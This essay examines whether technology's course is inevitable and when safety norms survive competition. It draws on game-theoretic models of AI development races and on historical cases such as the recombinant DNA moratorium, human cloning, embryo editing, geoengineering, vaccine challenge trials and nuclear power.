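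Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, used the term "technological momentum" to explain why an early lead becomes hard to reverse. As a technical system grows, it acquires trained staff, specialised equipment and organisations that depend on it, and it begins to shape its surroundings more than they shape it. The German chemical firm BASF, for example, learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure, and expanded greatly during the First World War. After the war it needed new uses for its experts and equipment, so it applied similar methods to making methanol and then petrol from coal. Cheap oil made the petrol unprofitable, and in 1933 IG Farben, the company into which BASF had merged, signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for the petrol.

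Hughes thought that a large enough shock could overcome a technology's momentum, even though that momentum can look like determinism to people who encounter the technology once it is established. American carmakers had invested in large cars for decades, but they still began to build smaller ones after the 1973 oil crisis.

### Are some advantages too great to refuse?

A determinist could accept all of this and still hold that nobody gives up a technology with an overwhelming advantage. Barnett and colleagues set aside nuclear power because other fuels can replace it, and human cloning because any competitive benefit would take decades to appear. They consider nuclear weapons the real test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful. They also cite Catholic monarchies that tried to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on encryption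 in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. But those governments were only trying to stop the spread of technologies that already existed. Smuggling a drawing of a machine is easier than inventing the machine, so these failures are weaker evidence about whether people can prevent a technology from being developed.

Drago notices that the essay begins with a claim about technology in general and ends with one about technologies that bring a decisive advantage. He complains that nothing could refute the narrower claim, because whenever people forgo a technology, defenders of the claim can say that its advantage was not decisive. This complaint is only partly fair, because experts can judge in advance whether a technology would pay off quickly and whether anything else could do the same job. A determinist could therefore list decisive technologies today and check in thirty years whether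 people had developed them. But Barnett and colleagues offer no such list, and they explained away the absence of cloning after it was already known.

Drago's argument about substitutes is better. Solar and wind power once cost much more than coal. Governments subsidised them because of the harm that fossil fuels do, manufacturers cut costs as they produced more equipment, and renewables now often cost less than fossil fuels. Drago says they produce close to half of the world's electricity, but that is nearer to their share of generating capacity, and they actually supply about a third. Fossil fuels are still heavily used, so nobody has given up a decisive technology. But Barnett and colleagues themselves say that a technology is easy to constrain when it has a good substitute, and renewable energy shows that people can create a substitute on purpose. Whether a technology is irreplaceable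 therefore depends partly on what people chose to research earlier.

Drago hopes that AI tools which help workers can compete in the same way with systems that replace them, especially if developers start while ordinary people still have wages to spend. Barnett and colleagues point out that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The comparison with energy works against Drago here, because someone who switches on a lamp doesn't care which power station is running, while an employer who can do without a worker saves a wage. Tools for workers will compete only where the person still adds something that the machine cannot.

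Both sides have a financial interest in the answer. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users. He accuses Mechanize of preaching inevitability to recruit scarce researchers, but his own essay urges the same people to join the opposite project. If these researchers are as scarce as he says, their choice of employer can affect the pace of development, and Mechanize's job advertisement suggests that the company agrees.

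A single person's decision can occasionally matter far more than that. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of five approaching American missiles and correctly judged it to be a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had retaliated, a nuclear war would have altered the course of technology. People's choices can therefore change the future substantially. But Petrov's decision was about using weapons that already existed. One scientist's refusal to work on them would probably not have prevented their invention, since different inventors often arrive at the same idea when many people are pursuing it.

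### How many technologies have people given up?

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it or abandoned it after development, but he warns that many need much more analysis. His examples in Verfassungsblog show why, because the motives are mixed. He writes that English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. If so, even an imaginary law can hold back a technology. But hand sawyers also hated the mills, and a crowd wrecked a new one at Limehouse in London in 1768, so investors had another reason to stay away.

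Other cases look more like ordinary decisions about cost or usefulness. The United States abandoned Project West Ford, a plan to secure its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, but a general with no moral objection could have rejected it for its inefficiency alone. It would have had the yield of 10,000 one-megaton bombs. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the yield to the power of two-thirds, so Teller's bomb would have flattened about 460 times the area of a one-megaton bomb, far less than 10,000 separate bombs would have.

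Maas accepts that actors dropped some technologies because they thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He attributes other cases to political instability, bureaucratic infighting or diplomatic haggling, and only a few to genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure. Those few show that norms can matter, but the catalogue cannot show how often they succeed because, like the lists of multiple discoveries, it contains only cases that fit the description. Maas's point that people overlook abandoned projects does not solve this, since most forgotten projects were probably bad ideas. A fairer test would be to list all the technologies that looked feasible and valuable in, say, 1950, and find out which ones nobody built and why.

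### If every technology arrives eventually

Nick Bostrom has proposed a more careful version of the view that technology has a fixed destination, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture sets no date and concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, so crossing the Atlantic by airship would count as much as crossing it by aeroplane. Bostrom recognised that it would be false if research in general continued but people never developed some important technology. A permanent, worldwide safety norm would have this effect, so the conjecture rests on the unproven assumption that no such norm will last. The assumption is plausible over thousands of years, because the norm would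 have to survive every war and change of government in that time.

But even if the conjecture is true, people can affect the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a defence against it in 30, and that each year in between carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those ten years is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 percent. A norm that delays the dangerous technology by five years without slowing work on the defence reduces this risk to about 10 percent, and a ten-year delay eliminates it. Delaying both technologies by fifty years would leave the risk at 18 percent, although the people alive during those fifty years would benefit.

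Developers can't always build the defence first. Vaccine researchers usually need the virus, and what they learn about it may help someone who wants to make it more dangerous. A shield maker needs some idea of how hard the arrows will hit, even if, as Drago remarks, nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. In other cases there is no technical obstacle. Straps and buckles are much older than cars, yet Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt only in 1959, decades after driving became common. A rule requiring even simple belts in the 1920s would have saved many lives without stopping the spread of the car.

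## How does competition wear down a norm, and when does the norm survive?

A carmaker that fitted seat belts in the 1920s would have paid for them while its rivals sold cheaper cars. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a general theory of this kind of pressure, which he called military–economic adaptationism. According to the theory, competition between firms and between states limits which technologies and institutions can last. Ellul had described technological determinism without giving a mechanism for it, and Dafoe offered his theory as one. The mechanism works even if nobody reveres efficiency, because some values cause the people who hold them to lose money or territory.

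### How rivals remove those who hold back

States and firms use different methods, some of which bring more wealth or military power. A state that falls behind often copies its rivals. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, a new Japanese government abolished the privileges of the samurai, conscripted commoners and bought Western arms.

A state that copies its rivals too late may be conquered. In eighteenth-century Poland, any single deputy could block legislation, and parliament limited the army to about 24,000 men. Prussia had less than half as many people but kept well over 100,000 soldiers. The Poles abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. The threat of conquest can lead states to copy their rivals even without a war. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International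 System* argues that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion.

Rivals can also outgrow a state that gives up a productive technology. Suppose two economies start out equal, but the one without the technology grows by 1 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent. The faster-growing economy is only about 10 percent larger after ten years, but after seventy years it is about twice as large and can pay for twice the army with the same share of its income.

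This is why the effect is stronger over long periods. In a single decade, a firm with a rich owner or loyal customers can keep an expensive principle, and a government can subsidise one. The effect is also stronger at larger scales. One firm's choice may depend on its founder's conscience, but such peculiarities tend to cancel out across thousands of firms. A state can also protect its firms from one another with a law that binds them all, but no higher government exists to protect states from one another in the same way. Historians who study one workshop can therefore find real choices, like those Noble found in machine tools, even if industrial countries grow more alike over a century.

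According to the theory, a norm can survive competition in two cases. The first is when following it puts competitors at too small a disadvantage to affect anyone's survival. The second is when every competitor follows it, since then restraint puts none of them behind the others. However, each competitor may then gain by breaking the norm while the others follow it.

### A race between two firms

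In an invented example, two firms are developing the same product, and the first to finish earns 100. Each has a safety check that slows it down. If both keep the check, they are equally likely to win, so each earns 50 on average. A firm that drops the check while its rival keeps it has a 90 percent chance of winning. Each dropped check brings an independent 10 percent chance of an accident, which costs each firm 100, whoever caused it.

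A firm that drops the check alone expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Its rival expects 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 0. If both drop it, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19 percent. A second accident does no further damage, so each firm expects 50 − 19 = 31.

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the check | 50 | 0 |
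| Firm drops the check | 80 | 31 |

A firm earns more by dropping the check, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and get 31 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Managers who believe in the check face the same payoffs as managers who don't, and if their firm is the only one to keep the check, it earns nothing and may eventually go out of business.

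If only one firm keeps the check, it cuts the accident risk from 19 percent to 10 percent, which is worth 9 to each firm. But its chance of winning falls from a half to a tenth, so it loses 40 in expected prize money, and its rival gains that 40. People outside the industry also benefit from the lower risk without paying for it.

A penalty can reverse the result. Dropping the check gains a firm 30 if the rival keeps it and 31 if the rival drops it, so an expected penalty above 31 makes keeping it the better choice in both cases. If the fine is 100, inspectors must catch more than 31 percent of violations. A fine of 25 would be too small even if they caught every violation.

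### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety do.

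Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But with *n* equal teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

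With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five. In this version of the model, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1.

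Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Knowing nothing is always safest, but when enmity is low and skill matters little, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

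More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. But it is hard to keep companies ignorant of each other when they hire each other's staff. A newer model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the usual result by showing that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

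### Pledges with penalties

Rivals might also promise each other to be careful. In the two-firm example, a promise with no penalty for breaking it changes nothing, because a firm whose rival has promised to keep the check still earns 80 by dropping it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises backed by penalties. In its model, developers compete in pairs for a large prize. A developer either follows safety precautions throughout or ignores them and moves faster, for instance at 1.5 times the speed. Ignoring them risks a setback that wipes out that developer's gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

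With that speed advantage, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. Below 33 percent, two reckless developers earn more than two careful ones, because 1.5 times the speed multiplied by the chance of keeping the winnings is more than 1. Above about 78 percent, carefulness spreads without any help. Between these figures, recklessness spreads even though both developers would do better if both were careful. The model is a poor guide to how much risk a society should accept, because in the model a setback hurts only the developer who caused it. The "collective" whose welfare Han and colleagues measure excludes anyone other than developers who might be harmed.

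If developers or an institution punish every unsafe choice, they also suppress risk-taking at the low end, where it would benefit the developers as a group. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge. A pledge binds only if both developers make it. Only a developer who breaks a binding pledge is punished, and the punishment slows that developer down. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge, punish a partner who breaks it, and take risks against anyone who refuses to pledge. Refusing then brings no advantage, because a developer who refuses never races against a careful rival.

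The scheme requires that punishing a developer who cheats slow the punisher down less than it slows the cheater. When both lose the same amount of speed, some developers pledge and then cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. Both arrangements depend on someone noticing the violation, which the model assumes will happen.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds of a related race. Unsafe development paid more immediately and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. This chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant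 difference. A player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

In a further analysis of 338 participants' choices, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment was not designed to test either pattern, and people playing a game may behave differently from a company's board. Still, the response to a rival's conduct fits the models and suggests that one visible violation can start others. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game and adopted more extreme policies than people did, so language models are probably poor substitutes for human players.

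### What if the winner also bears the catastrophe?

In the two-firm example, neither firm loses more from an accident than the prize is worth. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that the game changes if AI might kill everyone, including whoever builds it. In her version of an ordinary arms race, each side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side with more weapons takes 10 from the other, so building is always the better choice. In what she calls a suicide race, building destroys everyone, so neither side has any reason to build, whatever the other does.

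Grace also describes a case in between, where any building brings a 50 percent chance of destroying everyone, and survivors go back to the ordinary arms race. If one side stays out, the other should too, because building alone brings an expected loss of 1. But if one side builds, the other should also build, because it would lose 10 by staying out and expects to lose 6 by building. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice if the risk is below 45 percent and never is if the risk is above 90 percent. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and extinction is worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project.

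The two-firm example changes in the same way if accidents become more expensive. Once an accident costs each firm more than 400, a firm does better to keep the check as long as its rival keeps it. Above about 444, it does better to keep the check whatever its rival does. Between those figures, each firm will keep the check if it trusts the other to, so the firms need reassurance more than punishment.

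*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar objection and criticizes most public discussion for still assuming the dilemma. One reason for the assumption may be that companies and governments are plainly racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race even when they have nothing to gain from it. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

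*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race, and if it is high, the leader stops until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain.

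The firms may still accept a lot of risk. Suppose racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety research moves half as fast. Slowing to the pace of safety research then gives up about 5 percentage points of growth, so the firms benefit from slowing only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 5 percent a year. In the model, they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they cared about wider losses.

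Friends of Grace replied to her that if a rival will build powerful AI anyway, getting there first may be worth it even with a slim chance of surviving, because the winner's values could shape the whole future. Grace answers that a side worried about this might do better to work on safety, since its rival can use the results too. She built a rough model in which each side's safety work is half as useful to its rival as to itself. For some plausible numbers, a side should put all its effort into safety even though its rival puts all its effort into speed.

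A more serious difficulty is that actors disagree about the risk. In the surveys Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent, so half gave a lower figure. Suppose an accident in the two-firm example would cost each firm 1,000. One firm thinks dropping the check brings a 10 percent chance of an accident, and the other thinks 1 percent. The cautious firm will keep the check whatever its rival does. The optimistic firm expects to gain 40 in prize money and lose only 10 to accidents, so it drops the check and probably wins. If the cautious firm is right about the risk, keeping its own check does not protect anyone from the 10 percent chance of an accident that its rival has created.

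More competitors make such a mistake more likely. If each of five firms has an independent 20 percent chance of underestimating the danger badly enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. AI development also proceeds in small steps, most of which have been profitable and survivable, so a developer can agree that some future system would be a disaster for everyone and still see no reason to refuse to build the next system.

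Grace is right that danger by itself is no reason to race, and anyone who claims it is should say how large they think the risk is. But people will hold back to avoid a shared catastrophe only if they expect one. Better evidence about the risk can therefore strengthen a norm without changing anyone's values.

### When a norm survives

A firm with a secure lead gains little by dropping a safety norm. Suppose one firm in the original example has a 95 percent chance of winning if both firms keep the check, and a 98 percent chance if it alone drops it. Dropping the check would add 3 to its expected prize money and 10 to its expected accident costs, so it keeps the check. But if the other firm could raise its chance from 5 percent to 30 percent by dropping the check, it would gain 25 in expected prize money for the same 10 in expected accident costs. The leader may then have to reconsider keeping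 the check.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information and full enmity, the leader takes every precaution only if its lead is so large that a rival could not overtake it even by abandoning safety. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful. In their model, the risk depends only on the most advanced firm, so a follower can race to catch up without adding to the danger, and both can then slow down together.

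Having few competitors helps a norm survive because they are easier to watch and less likely to include a reckless optimist. But it is easy to undercount them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as one between two identical players, such as the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be competing. The number can also change, according to Dafoe's theory. A norm that holds among today's firms has to bind newcomers too, or the newcomers will gradually replace those firms.

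Detection matters most when rivals expect to meet again. Suppose the two firms run the original race repeatedly, and each keeps the check until it learns the other has dropped it, then both drop it for good. A firm that cheats gains 30 once and loses 19 in every later race. Keeping the check is the better choice if the chance of another race after each one is at least 61 percent. If a firm can cheat in two races before its rival finds out, that chance must be at least 78 percent.

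Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safer, but in their model teams choose a safety level only once, so information can tempt them to cut corners without letting them respond to a rival who does. The threat of a response is also useless if one victory ends the competition. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that existing models concentrate on such winner-takes-all races, and that AI development need not follow that pattern.

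Sanctions have to rise with the prize. If the prize in the original example rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, a firm gains about 390 by dropping the check, so a fine of 100 wouldn't deter it even if inspectors caught every violation. Reducing the prize also works. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI developers to commit in advance to sharing extraordinary profits widely. In the original example, keeping the check becomes the better choice in every case once the difference between winning and losing falls from 100 to below 22.5. If the winner kept 60 and gave the loser 40, the difference would be 20. Rivals would have to trust the agreement before the race began, because the winner would be tempted to break it.

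Losses that mostly fall on outsiders do not restrain a developer unless someone makes the developer pay for them. Suppose that after an accident, a court would make a firm that had dropped the check pay an extra 400 in damages. At a 10 percent chance of an accident, the expected cost is 40, more than the 31 that the firm could gain. But a firm with only 200 in assets can pay only 200, so its expected cost is 20 and it will drop the check. Requiring every firm to carry insurance for the full 400 would restore the deterrent if insurers were willing to provide it and charged more to firms that dropped the check.

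## When have norms held back technologies that promised large profits?

In the models of competition, a safety norm fails when breaking it wins a large prize and nobody can punish the winner. Genetic engineering came close to this in the 1970s. American biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and they soon realised that bacteria carrying human genes might make valuable drugs. But they stopped some of their own experiments, even though nobody had been harmed.

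### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria might endanger public health, and the laboratory gave up the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in 1973 to clone frog genes in bacteria. Their success suggested that bacteria could be used to produce drugs, but also that dangerous genes could cross between species.

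In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and other leading biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria an antibiotic resistance that their species lacked. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied. The moratorium lasted only seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most agreed to resume the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous.

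The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. Researchers had to work at one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers (P4). For riskier experiments they also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, wrote that he did not wait for an environmental review because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". Conscience and the opinion of colleagues had sustained the norm for about two years before the guidelines took effect. Under the guidelines, scientists who ignored it could lose their grants.

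The NIH soon began to relax the guidelines. In January 1980 it reduced the precautions for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain altogether (Johnson, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a 1982 briefing for Congress). Yi thinks the drive to commercialise gene cloning contributed to these changes. Fredrickson gave a different reason, that the biologists who drafted the rules had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

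The NIH probably relaxed its rules mainly because of the evidence about risk, since it relaxed them first for the strain that scientists understood best. In 1982 its advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary, but voted 17 to 3 for a version that still bound every institution with NIH funding. The NIH (2002) was still issuing revised guidelines twenty years later.

### The companies that the guidelines did not bind

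The guidelines did not cover research that companies paid for themselves. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA, but scientists lobbied against them and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, campaigned against legislation and, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, regretted supporting the moratorium.

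Johnson reported that most companies chose to comply anyway. They had practical reasons, because Congress might have revived one of the bills, and Cohen said that Stanford would require firms that licensed its gene-cloning patent to follow the guidelines. Some local governments also passed rules, although the National Library of Medicine wrongly says that no state or local controls became law. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, limited the amount of engineered bacteria that a company could grow. *Asilomar Goes Underground* reports that in 1982, while the biotechnology firm Biogen was negotiating with the city over a plant 100 times larger than the rules allowed, a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president then took samples from the sewers and answered questions from city officials.

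Stanford had applied for the patent in November 1974, during the moratorium that both inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had endorsed. The application broke no rule, and the patent eventually earned about $250 million. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several groups began racing to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's laboratory kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the breach, though it later destroyed them.

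Genentech avoided the NIH's strictest rules by hiring chemists to build the insulin gene artificially. The NIH had written those rules for natural DNA, which might carry unknown fragments of animal or viral genes, and an artificial gene contained none. *How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'* reports that in September 1978 Genentech announced it had cloned the human insulin gene in bacteria. Yi argues that another group might have done so first if Asilomar had never happened. The norm encouraged Genentech to choose a method without the hazard that the rules addressed, but it did not keep insulin off the market.

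The moratorium faced little competitive pressure, because no company was close to selling a product in 1974. By 1977 a firm could hope to make large profits, and a norm still backed only by a letter and a conference would probably not have survived.

### Cloned and edited children

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning human babies, and nobody is known to have produced one. The company Clonaid claimed a success in 2002 but never offered proof. The method is also wasteful and dangerous. Chinese researchers who cloned monkeys in 2018 placed 79 embryos in surrogate mothers to obtain two healthy infants. A fertility clinic with that record would soon face lawsuits, even where cloning is legal.

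There is some demand for cloning, since people pay about $50,000 to have a dead dog cloned. But most couples who cannot conceive can use donated eggs or sperm instead. The ban on human cloning has probably discouraged researchers from making the procedure safer, but it has faced little competitive pressure. This is roughly why Barnett and colleagues set the case aside.

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third edited child was born the following year. Their fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing put the children at risk for little benefit. Scientists around the world condemned him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen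 sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

The norm against creating gene-edited babies did not stop He Jiankui, but his punishment served as a warning to others, and by the end of 2025 no other scientist had credibly claimed to have produced one. Embryo testing, the main alternative to editing, also reduced the temptation, since most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can use it to choose an embryo without the disease.

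Several American start-ups nevertheless took up embryo editing in 2025. Manhattan Genomics said it wanted to correct the mutations behind inherited diseases. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It promised not to attempt a pregnancy until research had shown the method to be safe. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. Three scientific and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. The moratorium will be harder to keep than the norm He Jiankui broke, because he was one scientist working largely in secret, while these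 companies have investors and can choose the country with the weakest law.

### Cooling the planet

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that solar geoengineering with reflective particles would cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion a year in damage by mid-century. It also estimates that a single large country could expect to gain only about $10 billion a year, and notes that a coastal city could protect itself for the same cost or less by building levees. The largest oil companies earned $10–25 billion a year and might have liked an alternative to cutting emissions, but customers and governments could have punished them for trying geoengineering.

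Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006 with an article arguing that scientists should study it. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Some of that increase would have come without him, because concern about climate change was also growing. But the field grew much faster than climate science as a whole, which suggests that the taboo had kept researchers away.

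Opponents then concentrated on outdoor experiments. AI Impacts counts two attempts at stratospheric experiments after 2010, neither of which went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed them, government agencies rarely funded them, and environmental groups campaigned against each one, sometimes with indigenous organisations. AI Impacts concludes that the lack of experiments also holds large countries back. That may be partly why, but a country that changed the world's weather would also risk a serious conflict with its neighbours, and $10 billion a year would be little compensation for that. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) adds that it is unsurprising that no country has deployed the technology yet, because the particles would work within months or years and the worst effects of warming are still to come. The lack of research is harder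 to explain without the norm.

Private companies have begun to test the norm against solar geoengineering. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022 and began selling "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. Mexico responded by announcing a ban. The quantities were far too small to affect the climate, and the company measured so little that the launches hardly counted as experiments. Stardust Solutions, founded in Israel, is a more serious challenge. It raised $60 million in 2025 to develop a particle that it hopes to patent and sell to governments, along with the equipment to spread it. No company was cooling the planet on a meaningful scale by the end of that year. But a firm with a patent and a government contract could capture some of the value of cooling the planet, which had previously belonged to nobody in particular,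 and would have a financial reason to campaign against the norm.

### Deliberate infection during the pandemic

American ethics boards gained legal power over medical research in 1974, after scandals such as the one at the Willowbrook school, where researchers had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. The boards still approve some challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, but the trade publication PharmaVoice reports that only about 30 start each year, or 2 percent of infectious disease studies.

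AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have made covid vaccines available two months earlier. It spreads the pandemic's cost to the United States, $10–22 trillion, evenly over 25 months, which puts the toll of a two-month delay at $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American deaths. Comparing death rates before and after vaccination gives only about 20,000 deaths, although AI Impacts considers both figures too low. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another estimate, that the trials could have saved one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

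The two-month figure assumes that researchers could have been ready by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. But AI Impacts says that preparation normally takes 12 to 18 months, with a minimum of eight. Researchers who started in March 2020 and took eight months would have been ready in November, when Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked. To save two months, they would have had to prepare in four months, half that minimum, or to have kept laboratories ready before the pandemic. AI Impacts also describes a plan that might have saved six months by exposing volunteers directly to sick people, but calls it very speculative. The norm may therefore have had its largest effect before the pandemic, if decades of caution left researchers without the facilities to act quickly.

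AI Impacts thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit from an earlier vaccine, though Korzekwa is less sure. Either way, the companies' share would have been at most about a thousandth of the total benefit. Governments stood to gain far more and oversaw the ethics boards, but chose not to overrule them.

### Did regulation make American reactors expensive?

Nuclear power looks like a better test, because a utility that builds a cheap power plant keeps much of the saving. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) considers a scenario in which reactors replace coal for 20 percent of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. The switch would prevent about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution each year and, if each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, save the country $16 billion a year.

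The $20 saving depends on "a different regulatory regime". One of the calculations behind it assumes that American builders could match South Korea's construction costs, which are a quarter of America's. Replacing natural gas with nuclear power would save almost no money, though it would avoid about 2,000 deaths a year. Gas is now the largest source of American electricity, so a utility that declines to build a reactor gives up much less than the $20 figure implies.

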